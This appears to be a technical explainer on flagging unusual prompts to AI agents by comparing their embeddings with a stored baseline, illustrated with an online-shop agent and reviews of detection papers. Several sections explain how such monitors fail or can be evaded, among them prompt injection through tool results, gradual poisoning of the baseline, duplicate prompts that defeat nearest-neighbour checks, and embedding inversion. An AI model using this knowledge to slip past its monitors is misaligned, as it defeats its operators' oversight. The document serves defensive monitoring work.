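# Detecting unusual prompts to AI agents by comparing their embeddings with past prompts

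## Prompts, embeddings and anomaly detection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as search, email or a database. Its prompts are the texts it receives to act on, whether from a user, a document or a tool. Many agents do a narrow job, so most of their prompts resemble earlier ones. A prompt anomaly detector uses this similarity to look for attacks on the agent, including kinds nobody has catalogued. It stores past prompts in numerical form, measures how far each new prompt is from them, and flags the distant ones so that the operator can block or inspect them.

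Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. Over several months it has received thousands of prompts, nearly all about late parcels, wrong sizes, refunds and invoices. A customer now writes, "Has my parcel left the warehouse yet?" Before the prompt reaches the agent, an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The detector compares this embedding with the baseline, which is the stored embeddings of past prompts, and computes an anomaly score that rises as the prompt becomes less like the baseline. If the score exceeds the shop's threshold, the detector flags the prompt; otherwise the prompt goes through.

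The parcel question is similar to many prompts in the baseline, so it passes. The detector flags a message asking for the addresses of everyone who ordered last week, because almost nothing in the baseline is close to it. The detector has no rule about addresses. The message stands out only because the shop's customers do not normally write such things, and a harmless question about whether the shop sponsors a football club might stand out just as much.

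### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get nearby lists. Small embedding models produce a few hundred numbers per text, while Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a Google model that produces 3,072. Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin of a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

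cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the first number of a times the first number of b, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The fraction is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. The past prompt "Where is my order?" has the embedding (4, 3), the new parcel question has (3, 4), and the request for addresses has (−3, 4). All three have length 5, so the cosine between any two is their dot product divided by 25. The cosine with the past prompt is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the parcel question and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 for the request for addresses. If the anomaly score is one minus the cosine, the parcel question scores 0.04 and the request for addresses scores 1, so any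 threshold between those scores flags only the request for addresses. Doubling the parcel question's embedding to (6, 8) would leave its cosine at 0.96, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

A real baseline holds many prompts, so the detector also needs a rule for combining the comparisons. One of the simplest is averaging. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses it on a model's replies instead of its prompts. It averages the embeddings of replies known to be safe, computes one minus the cosine between a new reply's embedding and that average, and flags unusually large values. A detector can instead compare each prompt with its nearest stored neighbour.

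These distances are informative only because developers train the embedding model to make them so. Without that training, an ordinary language model's internal vectors are a poor measure of similarity. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averaged the outputs of BERT, a 2018 language model, and tested whether the cosine between two sentences' vectors rose with human ratings of their similarity. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 across seven test sets, lower than the 0.61 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Training the same kind of network on labelled sentence pairs raised the average to 0.75.

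Current training works by contrast. Each example pairs a text with another that belongs with it, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Developers load many pairs into a batch and adjust the model until each text q has a higher cosine with its own partner p⁺ than with the partners of the other texts. In its simplest form, the quantity that Shanbhogue and colleagues minimise for each text is

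−log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every partner in the batch, including the right one, and τ is a constant that sets how much more weight close wrong partners get than distant ones. The expression approaches zero as the right partner's share of the sum approaches one. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that in large batches and narrow domains, some of the supposed mismatches are really matches, and training pushes them apart. This could happen to a shop that fine-tuned an embedding model on its own log, where every text concerns an order. The objective also doesn't measure harm or intent. How close two embeddings are depends on which texts were paired in training, and questions and answers are paired largely by subject matter.

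Embeddings also make comparison fast. BERT on its own has to process two sentences together to compare them, and Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 50 million runs of the model, or 65 hours. Embedding each sentence once took about 5 seconds, and computing the cosines took another hundredth of a second. The shop therefore runs the embedding model once per new prompt, then calculates the cosines between the new embedding and those of past prompts.

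### Four methods with overlapping names

Several research fields work on problems of this kind, and *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some papers use the fields' names interchangeably. It distinguishes them with the example of a set of horses, where a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. The first three rows of the table follow the definitions in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

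| Method | Data it needs | What a flag means | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Normal prompts, treated as one group | The prompt departs from what the operator defined as normal | A request for the whole customer list |
| Novelty detection | Known prompts, in one or several categories | The prompt fits no known category and may be worth learning from | The first questions about a new gift card |
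| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually prompts with category labels, and a classifier that sorts them | The classifier should not try to sort this prompt | A job application reaching a program that sorts messages into delivery, refund and invoice |
| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | Examples of attacks and of harmless prompts | The prompt resembles the attacks in the training data | A message close to one from a recorded attack |

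Surveys draw these boundaries differently. For Yang and colleagues, an anomaly can differ from normal data in meaning or only in surface form. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) limits anomaly detection to changes in surface form and uses out-of-distribution detection for changes in meaning. Under those definitions, the request for the customer list would be out-of-distribution but not anomalous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists training data as one difference between the two, with anomaly detection typically using only normal examples and out-of-distribution detection using labelled categories.

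For an operator, the more useful test is what data a detector learns from, because that determines what someone has to collect. By that test, the shop's detector does anomaly detection. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents its system as out-of-distribution detection, but that system also does anomaly detection by this test, because it learns from about 40,000 safe prompts, with no categories and no harmful examples. "Out-of-distribution" is used broadly here to mean that a prompt comes from a different source or population than the baseline.

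A flag from a classifier trained on labelled attacks can be more informative than a flag from any of these methods, because it means that the prompt resembles an attack, not just that it is unusual. Such classifiers do well on prompts similar to their training data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports accuracies of 94% and 96% for a classifier over embeddings on two collections of prompts, and 82% on a third, with training and test examples from the same collection each time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the attacks varied while the decision settings of four prompt-injection detectors stayed fixed. The strongest detector, a general language model that judged each input, missed 31% of attacks in one comparison and was fully confident in those wrong answers. Ganguly and colleagues argue that relying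 on known attacks is a structural problem, because defenders must keep extending their catalogue while an attacker needs only one form that it lacks. Their alternative treats adversarial prompts as out-of-distribution by definition, which is an assumption rather than a finding.

A method can use cosine similarity without being anomaly detection. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) stores the embeddings of 13,811 known attack prompts and flags a new prompt when its highest cosine similarity with any of them reaches a threshold. The calculation is the same as the shop's, but the stored prompts are attacks instead of ordinary prompts, so the method flags new prompts that are close to them instead of far away. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures the cosine distance between a clean prompt and the same prompt with an injection added. Despite the "zero-shot"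 in its title, the method fine-tunes its embedding models on pairs of clean and injected prompts, and to that extent it belongs with the classifiers in the last row.

### Attacks and error rates

Two kinds of attack recur in this literature, prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document or a tool result, such as a delivery note that the shop's agent reads while looking up an order. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that a model was trained to refuse. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) similarly describes prompts that circumvent a model's safety constraints. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something it should refuse to anybody, whereas an injection may get an agent to do something ordinary,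 such as issuing a refund, on the instructions of someone with no right to give them.

The true positive rate of a detector is the share of malicious prompts that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so neither rate means much without the other. Researchers therefore often report two summary figures:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a detector below 0.5 ranks the prompts backwards.
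- FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of malicious prompts.

Suppose the shop tests its detector on 10 harmless and 20 malicious prompts. Eight of the harmless prompts score 0.30 or less, and the other two score 0.45 and 0.60. Eighteen of the malicious prompts score above 0.60, one scores 0.40, and one scores 0.18, which is higher than only five of the harmless prompts. There are 10 × 20 = 200 ways to pair a harmless prompt with a malicious one. The malicious prompt scores higher in 180 + 8 + 5 = 193 of them, so the AUROC is 0.965. To catch 95% of the malicious prompts, or 19 of the 20, the shop must set the threshold just under 0.40. Two of the ten harmless prompts also score above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 20%, and the detector would stop one in five honest customers even though its AUROC is close to 1.

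Readers of published figures need to check which class counts as positive, because papers differ. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as positive, as in the example. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite convention for anomaly detection, with normal examples as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the direction of the score is also reversed. FPR@95 changes, because under the second convention it measures the share of anomalies the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

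### Origins in intrusion detection

The approach is much older than language models. Denning (1987) proposed a general model for detecting break-ins to computer systems, based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in audit records, which log who did what on a system. The model consists of statistical profiles of how users and other actors behave towards files, programs and other objects, and rules for learning this behaviour from the records and detecting abnormal behaviour. It does not depend on any particular system, vulnerability or type of intrusion.

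Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, profiled programs by recording short sequences of system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. They found that these sequences separated normal from abnormal operation in several common UNIX programs. They recorded normal behaviour both by deliberately running a program through as many of its normal uses as possible and by tracing it in live use. Similarly, the shop can write sample questions or store real ones.

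Machine learning researchers have also studied this problem under the name one-class classification, which means learning to recognise one class from examples of that class alone. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) traces the term to a 1993 paper by Moya and colleagues. One method it reviews encloses almost all the training examples in the smallest possible sphere and rejects whatever falls outside. The paper also explains that without examples from outside the class, nobody can estimate how many outsiders the detector will accept. The same limit applies to prompts. The shop can run its detector on ordinary prompts to count how many it flags, but it needs examples of attacks to estimate how many the detector would miss.

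Manevitz and Yousef (2001), in *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification*, brought one-class methods to text, using a standard set of Reuters documents represented in several ways, including by word frequencies. Their support vector machines, which fit a boundary around the training documents, did better than most of the alternatives, but performance depended heavily on the choice of representation, in ways the researchers could not explain. Text embeddings later offered a learned alternative to these hand-chosen representations. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compared two anomaly detectors that used language-model embeddings with the simpler approach of showing a language model 100 normal texts and asking it to score new ones. The embedding-based detectors did better on most datasets, but the language model did better on IMDB and SST-2, two collections of film reviews in which the task depends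 on sentiment, and a change of sentiment does not necessarily move a text far in embedding space.

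## Which past prompts count as normal

A detector can only compare a new prompt with the prompts its operator has stored, so what a flag means depends on which prompts are in this baseline. To define the baseline exactly, the operator has to state whose prompts it holds, what period they come from, which embedding model processed them all and how new prompts get added. Some detectors discard the individual embeddings and keep only a summary, such as their average and spread. The operator decides to call the stored prompts normal, but that doesn't make them safe, since a log that nobody has read may already contain attacks.

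### Four sources of normal prompts

The shop could build its baseline from the agent's past prompts, those of similar agents, a curated set of safe prompts, or the documents the agent uses to answer questions.

| Baseline | What a large distance means | A harmless prompt it may flag | An unwanted prompt it may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | People do not normally ask this agent such things | The first question about a new gift card | A dishonest refund request in the usual wording |
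| Pooled history of similar agents | No agent in the pool normally receives such prompts | A question about a product that only this shop sells | A request for suppliers' bank details, if a purchasing agent is in the pool |
| Curated safe prompts | The prompt is unlike the requests that the curators chose | A pasted tracking record full of codes | A polite request for the customer list |
| The agent's documents | The documents probably do not answer the prompt | "Thanks, it arrived this morning" | A hostile question about the returns policy |

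Software for baselines of the first kind already exists. Mnemo, an open-source package that stores memories for AI agents, can keep one baseline per agent. It scores the records an agent saves for later use instead of its prompts, but the calculation would be the same. The package stores the average μ and the variance v of each of the embedding's d dimensions, and scores a new embedding x as

score = √[ (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / vᵢ ]

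Each deviation is divided by its usual size, so an ordinary record scores about 1. The check is off by default, and Mnemo suggests a starting threshold of 3.0. But suppose that all embeddings have length 1, that the stored ones have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, and that every dimension varies equally. An embedding at right angles to the average would then score only 1.73, and one pointing in the opposite direction would score 2.41, so the threshold would flag nothing. Real embeddings vary more in some dimensions than in others, which can raise the scores, but an operator would need to test the threshold on its own records. The package's own test of a flagged record uses one that is 50 standard deviations from the average in every dimension.

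Pooling the history of similar agents gives more data sooner. If the shop's owner runs ten shops, a question that is new at one may be common at the others. But a prompt then passes if it is ordinary for any agent in the pool, and the owner has to know which agents do similar work. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the monitoring company Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations often don't have a good understanding of which agents they have.

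A curated set of safe prompts requires no history. Ganguly and colleagues took roughly 40,000 safe prompts in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions for language models. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 on code and 0.998 on human resources, without prompts collected for either field. However, the harmless prompts in those tests came from a held-out part of the same collections, and a shop's customers write differently from the prompts in them. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports the effect of such a difference in an extended evaluation of a detector for AI models that process images as well as text. The detector models only harmless inputs, and its performance fell significantly when the test included harmless inputs of a kind missing from the training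 data.

A detector that uses documents as its baseline measures whether a question is on topic. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* on chatbots that answer from a fixed collection of texts, including a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. They found the main directions in which the documents' embeddings vary and projected each question's embedding onto them. Their methods also learned from labelled on-topic and off-topic questions, so the results do not measure a document baseline alone. The methods were between 85% and 98.5% accurate at telling COVID-19 questions from questions about other subjects. On 201 messages from a real attack on the vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan, they were between 51% and 77% accurate.

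In a further test, the researchers' best model wrongly rejected 16 of 150 vaccine questions and let through 102 of 150 messages from the 4chan attack. Human raters gave the chatbot's answers to those 102 messages an average of 4.54 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.04 for its answers to the 48 messages the model caught. The likely reason is that many of the hostile messages were about vaccines, so the documents contained relevant information. Hostile messages like these are also hard to catch with a detector that measures topic.

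### Comparing a prompt with its own clean version

The method in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, called ZEDD, needs no history of normal prompts. It compares a prompt x′ with a clean version x of the same prompt, using an embedding model f:

Drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

A large distance means that the prompt differs a lot from its clean version, regardless of whether people normally send the agent such prompts.

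The researchers started from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft collection of emails that people wrote to attack an email assistant. They instructed GPT-3.5 to rewrite the attacks, keeping the task but removing the malicious behaviour. This gave about 86,000 pairs of one injected and one clean text, and they generated as many pairs of two clean texts. They labelled the clean pairs "similar" and the mixed pairs "not similar", and used about a tenth of the training pairs to fine-tune four encoders.

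To find a threshold, they fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the drift scores. The curve with the lower average stands for clean pairs and the other for injected pairs. If p is the height of each curve and w its share of the pairs, the two are equally likely at the score t where

w_clean × p_clean(t) = w_injected × p_injected(t)

A search then adjusts the threshold to flag about half of all pairs while keeping the false positive rate, estimated from the fitted clean curve, at or below 3%. A target of one half suited the test set, which contained 25,801 clean pairs and 25,802 injected ones, but it would not suit live traffic in which attacks are rare.

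| Encoder | Accuracy | Injected pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged, as reported | Clean pairs flagged, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 95.46% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The false positive rates in the last column can be calculated from the first two columns of figures. With equal numbers of clean and injected pairs, the false positive rate must be 1 plus the true positive rate minus twice the accuracy. None of the reported false positive rates matches this formula. The Sentence-BERT row is also inconsistent with the results by attack category, because the encoder flagged between 86.2% and 95.9% of injected pairs in every category, and those rates cannot average to 81.78%.

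The paper's headline false positive rate of under 3% is the average of the four reported rates, and Llama 3's rate is higher, at 5.5%. Raising the cap to 5% and then to 10% left Llama 3's rate at 5.4%. The cap applies to the fitted curve, so if real clean pairs produce more high scores than the curve predicts, the detector will flag more of them than the cap allows. In the recalculated figures, three of the four encoders exceeded 3%.

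The larger difficulty is that in live use the shop receives only the customer's message, with no clean version to compare it with. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the clean version from a text already known to be an attack. The shop could ask a language model to write a clean version of every prompt, but that model would have to read the injection and remove it without obeying it. If it could do so reliably, the shop could give the agent the cleaned text instead. The quality of the cleaning is also doubtful, because in four of the paper's five sample pairs the clean version still asks for the email that the attacker wanted sent. The rewriting mostly removed false claims of authority, stray symbols and imitation system markup, so the encoders may have learned to recognise those instead of the unwanted request.

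The paper calls ZEDD "zero-shot" in the sense that an operator fine-tunes the encoder once and then applies it without further training. The abstract makes a broader claim, that ZEDD needs no prior knowledge of attack types. The fine-tuning pairs and the test pairs came from the same collection and the same five attack categories, so the test doesn't show how ZEDD would do on a new kind of attack.

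### How much history a baseline needs

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse and three colleagues at Amazon Web Services, and from Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Their advice concerns traffic, sequences of calls and access to resources rather than embeddings of prompts, but detecting unusual prompts also requires a baseline.

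The number of days in a baseline is a poor measure of how much it covers. If a kind of request makes up a share p of an agent's prompts, and prompts arrive independently, the chance that n stored prompts include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a harmless kind of request makes up one prompt in a thousand. In 30 days, an agent that receives 500 prompts a day stores 15,000 and will almost certainly have some examples, while an agent that receives five a day stores 150 and has an 86% chance of having none. Real prompts also vary with the season, so a shop's baseline from thirty days in spring will contain no questions about Christmas deliveries, however many prompts the agent receives.

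A new agent has no history, which engineers call the cold start problem. Mnemo flags nothing until the baseline is large enough; its *Module embedding_baseline* describes smaller samples as too noisy to score against. The package's tests treat 5 records as too few and 60 as enough. engramai, a Rust package that makes a similar check on other measurements, returns a score of zero when it has too little data. Both approaches avoid many false alarms but leave a new agent without this protection. Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents are running during the month it takes to accumulate the data. Rittenhouse and Johnson's main safeguard blocks every tool call that a policy does not expressly allow, so it does not depend on a baseline.

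The shop could also start with a curated set or a similar agent's history and move to the agent's own prompts as they accumulate. The meaning of a flag will change as the comparison set changes. In the first week, a flag might mean only that a message does not resemble the sample questions staff wrote.

Some agents may never build up a useful history. A general-purpose assistant may draft a contract in the morning and plan a holiday in the afternoon, and after a year its history may be so varied that almost any new prompt is close to a past one. Other agents exist too briefly to have a history. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. For such agents, an operator can keep a baseline for each type of task instead of each agent, provided the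 operator knows which task an agent is doing. According to the same article, an agent's actions are similarly hard to judge without knowing what somebody asked it to do.

In November 2026 Abnormal AI reported that 46% of security professionals considered themselves not at all effective at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents, while about two in five considered their organisations very or extremely effective. The survey covered 525 professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Although 87% of security teams said baselining of users and systems in general was mostly or fully in operation, only about half maintained baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

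These are self-ratings, and they cover agents' behaviour as a whole, not just prompts. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it advertises behavioural baselines for every user, application and agent. Still, the split in answers is plausible, because a team with one order-tracking agent has a much easier job than a team with hundreds of general assistants.

### Keeping a baseline up to date

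What people ask an agent changes gradually over time. This is called drift, and the operator causes some of it. AWS lists model updates, revised prompt templates, new tools and new data sources among the changes that can alter an agent's behaviour or introduce new problems. A revised template can shift the embeddings of every prompt at once, even if customers ask the same things as before. AWS's *Agentic security* therefore recommends "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve".

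The simplest policy is a frozen baseline, which does not change after the operator approves it. Later prompts cannot corrupt it, but false alarms increase as the agent's work changes. A sliding window keeps only the latest prompts, such as the last 10,000 or those from the last 90 days. It adapts to changes in the agent's work, but it drops old tasks, including seasonal ones that will come back.

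Detectors that store only an average can update it with each admitted prompt:

m′ = (1 − a)m + ax

Here m is the old average, x is the new prompt's embedding, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the new prompt counts. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards. Its average is (1, 0), a typical gift-card question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the shop flags anomaly scores above 0.3. The cosine is 0.6, so the first question scores 0.4 and the detector flags it. A member of staff approves it, and with a = 0.1 the new average is

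m′ = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 0.08)

The next gift-card question scores 0.34, and the detector flags it too. After a second approval, the average is (0.924, 0.152). A third gift-card question then scores 0.28 and passes. A parcel question at (1, 0) still scores only 0.01.

This adaptation doesn't last. If two parcel questions arrive before the third gift-card question, the average moves back far enough that the gift-card question scores just over 0.3 and the detector flags it. With these numbers, gift cards would have to make up roughly 16% of prompts for questions about them to pass regularly. A smaller a makes the average steadier but doesn't change that share, because a single average always sits near the most common task. The shop could instead keep a separate average for each task, or store individual prompts and compare each new prompt with the nearest one, in which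 case one approved gift-card question is enough to bring similar questions close to the baseline.

An operator can also let the weight *a* shrink as the history grows. The Mnemo package does this for two simpler measurements, the length of an agent's records and their rated importance. After n records, the next one has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so after 9,999 records, a new one moves the average by a ten-thousandth of the gap between its value and the average. This makes the average very stable, but slow to reflect a real change in the agent's work.

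### Unwanted prompts in the baseline

Automatically adding every unflagged prompt to the reference examples is faster than approving each one by hand, but it lets anyone who can write to the agent, or supply a document it reads, influence what the detector treats as normal. This breaks an assumption behind many tests of detectors. For example, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) evaluates methods for detecting indirect prompt injections on the condition that the adversary does not control the harmless reference examples.

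With the shop's moving average, the effect builds up gradually. A prompt at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.2 against the original average of (1, 0), so it passes and enters the baseline. If many such prompts arrive, the average moves towards (0.8, 0.6). Once it gets there, a prompt at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.04 instead of the original 0.4. No single update looks alarming, and the shift can be accidental, since an overactive mailing list could cause it. A baseline of individual prompts reacts faster, because once an unwanted prompt gets in, every later copy of it scores zero.

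Reviewing prompts before they join the baseline keeps out unwanted ones, as long as the reviewer recognises them. The review needs to include prompts that passed the detector, because these can shift the baseline without being caught. Mnemo lets operators go through quarantined records in chronological order, but a queue of flagged items leaves out the prompts that passed. A team with 500 prompts a day cannot read them all, but it can delay admission, group similar prompts, and have someone read a few from each group, with more attention to groups that have grown quickly or come mostly from one sender.

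A frozen reference copy of the baseline shows how far it has moved in total. In the example, the cosine between the original average and the shifted one is 0.8, an obvious difference when the shop compares them directly. The shop can also go back to the copy if needed. The comparison doesn't show whether an attack or gift cards caused the shift, so somebody still has to read the prompts that arrived in between. If the original month of data contained attacks, the copy includes them too.

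Trimming means dropping the most distant few percent of stored prompts whenever the operator rebuilds the baseline. This removes isolated prompts, which do the most damage when a detector compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbour. It removes few prompts from a large group of similar unwanted ones, because they are close to each other and may have pulled the centre towards them. It can also remove rare but legitimate requests, such as questions about customs forms that arrive a few times a year, and the detector will then flag the next one.

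### The privacy of stored embeddings

A baseline built from customers' messages holds personal information even if the operator deletes the text and keeps only the embeddings, because embeddings reveal part of what they encode. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes early attacks that recovered a text's words without their order, and later methods that reconstruct sentences. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that these attacks assume access to both the stored embeddings and the embedding model. Many operators use a commercial model that anyone can pay to use, so keeping the messages private depends largely on who can read the stored embeddings.

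Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. They tested 800 texts of each kind with one attack, so the rates may not hold for longer prompts or other attacks. But some prompts, such as "Has my parcel left the warehouse yet?", are shorter than the texts they tested, and even an imperfect reconstruction can reveal a name or an address.

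Technical defences offer only partial protection. One proposal multiplies all embeddings by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. Adding random noise weakens standard attacks, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) develops an attack aimed at embeddings protected this way. Noise also makes the distances the detector relies on less accurate.

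Elaasar and Lopes recommend assessing the risk explicitly and controlling access to stored embeddings. The shop should give its baseline the same access rules and deletion dates as the messages. Those deletion dates conflict with some protections against contamination, since a frozen reference copy keeps customers' data longer than a sliding window would. If the shop stores only averages and variances, it exposes much less about any one customer but can no longer compare a new prompt with its nearest neighbour.

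## Measuring distance from past prompts

Each way of scoring anomalies against a baseline assumes something about how normal prompts are distributed in embedding space, and makes mistakes where that assumption is wrong. In the formulas, x is the embedding of the new prompt and x₁, …, xₙ are the embeddings of the n past prompts. All are rescaled to length 1, which doesn't change the cosine similarity between any two of them.

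### Cosine to the mean

The cheapest score compares the new prompt with the average of the past ones:

score = 1 − cos(x, m), where m = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

The shop stores one vector and computes one cosine per prompt. The score assumes that normal prompts form a single compact group around m.

Comparing x with every past prompt and averaging the cosines looks more thorough, but it ranks prompts in exactly the same order. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, so

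average cosine = (x·x₁ + … + x·xₙ)/n = x·m = |m| cos(x, m)

The length |m| is the same for every new prompt, so the average cosine and the cosine with the mean rank new prompts in the same order. Comparing a new prompt with every past prompt and averaging the cosines therefore doesn't improve the ranking.

The mean can fail badly when an agent has more than one task. Suppose half of the shop's past prompts are about parcels and have the embedding (1, 0), while the other half are about invoices and have the embedding (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Somebody then asks for the delivery address and invoice of every customer. This request has something in common with both groups, and its embedding is (0.71, 0.71), which points in the same direction as the mean. Its cosine with the mean is therefore 1, and it gets the lowest possible anomaly score, 0. Every past prompt has a cosine of 0.71 with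 the mean and scores 0.29. Any threshold low enough to flag the request would also flag every past prompt.

Adding tasks also makes the mean worse at separating ordinary prompts from unrelated ones. If an agent has g equally common tasks whose embeddings are at right angles to one another, a past prompt's cosine with the mean is 1/√g, which is 0.5 for four tasks and 0.2 for twenty-five. A prompt unrelated to any of these tasks has a cosine of 0, however many there are.

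### Nearest neighbours and clusters

The nearest-neighbour score uses only the most similar past prompt:

score = 1 − max cos(x, xᵢ)

In the two-group example, the request for every customer's details has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour and scores 0.29, while another parcel or invoice question scores 0, so the unusual request now ranks above the normal ones. The only assumption behind this score is that a normal prompt is close to at least one prompt in the baseline.

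Many programs search for neighbours by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. For vectors of length 1 this makes no difference to the ranking, because

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

For embeddings scaled to unit length, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), so a shorter Euclidean distance always means a higher cosine similarity. Ganguly and colleagues rely on this identity in their detector. To switch between the two measures, the operator only has to convert the threshold. For example, a cosine distance of 0.3 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.6, or about 0.77.

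If the baseline contains one unwanted prompt, new copies of it score zero and get through. An operator can make this less likely by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest past prompt instead of the nearest, so that a copy scores zero only once k copies are stored. *Text-ADBench* uses k = 3. A larger k can also raise the scores of rare tasks. If the shop has stored two questions about customs forms, and their embeddings are at right angles to all the others, a third customs question scores 0 with k = 2 and 1 with k = 3.

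Duplicates weaken the protection too. If the shop's log holds the same automated notice 500 times, the three nearest neighbours of the next copy are all the same text, and k = 3 is no stricter than k = 1. Duplicates can also distort the threshold. PyOD's *Layer 1*, a guide to an open-source library of anomaly detectors, gives an example that connects a small text encoder to a nearest-neighbour detector. The sample baseline is four sentences about company results, each repeated 40 times. Every stored sentence has 39 exact copies, so its distance to its third or fifth neighbour is zero. If an operator set the threshold from these distances, it would also be zero, and the detector would flag any new wording, including the guide's own examples of normal text. Keeping one copy of each prompt, with a count, avoids both problems.

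Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. The operator sorts the baseline into groups of similar prompts, stores the centre cⱼ of each, and scores a new prompt by its closest centre:

score = 1 − max cos(x, cⱼ)

With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the request at 45 degrees again scores 0.29, after two comparisons instead of thousands. However, the operator has to choose the number of groups. A single group gives the mean again. A few large groups can absorb a rare task without moving their centres much, so prompts for that task still look unusual. With many groups, an isolated unwanted prompt may become the centre of its own group. Dropping the smallest groups also removes rare legitimate tasks, as trimming does. Duplicates pull centres towards the most repeated text in the log.

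### Local density

Nearest-neighbour detection applies the same threshold to every prompt, although some tasks produce much more varied prompts than others. Suppose the shop's invoice requests come from a web form and lie about 0.02 apart, while complaints, which customers write in their own words, lie about 0.3 apart. If somebody alters an invoice request so that it lies 0.1 from the nearest past ones, any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag ordinary complaints.

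Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, show the same problem with a sparse group of 400 points, a dense group of 100 and a stray point near the dense group. Their solution, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let d be the distance between two prompts, and let r(o) be the distance from a stored prompt o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

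reach(x, o) = max{ r(o), d(x, o) }

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k nearest neighbours o of x)

LOF(x) = average of density(o)/density(x) over the same neighbours

The maximum in the reach formula evens out random differences between prompts that are very close together. In the example, the form messages have a density of 1/0.02 = 50 and the altered request has a density of 1/0.1 = 10, so its local outlier factor is 50/10 = 5. A typical complaint has about the same density as its neighbours, so its factor is near 1. A threshold of 2 flags only the altered request.

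Breunig and colleagues also tried the method on 375 players in Germany's top football league. One of the strongest outliers was a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals, which would be ordinary for a forward, but no other goalkeeper had scored. This sensitivity to context is a drawback for the shop, because a customer who adds "please hurry" to the invoice form may also stand out.

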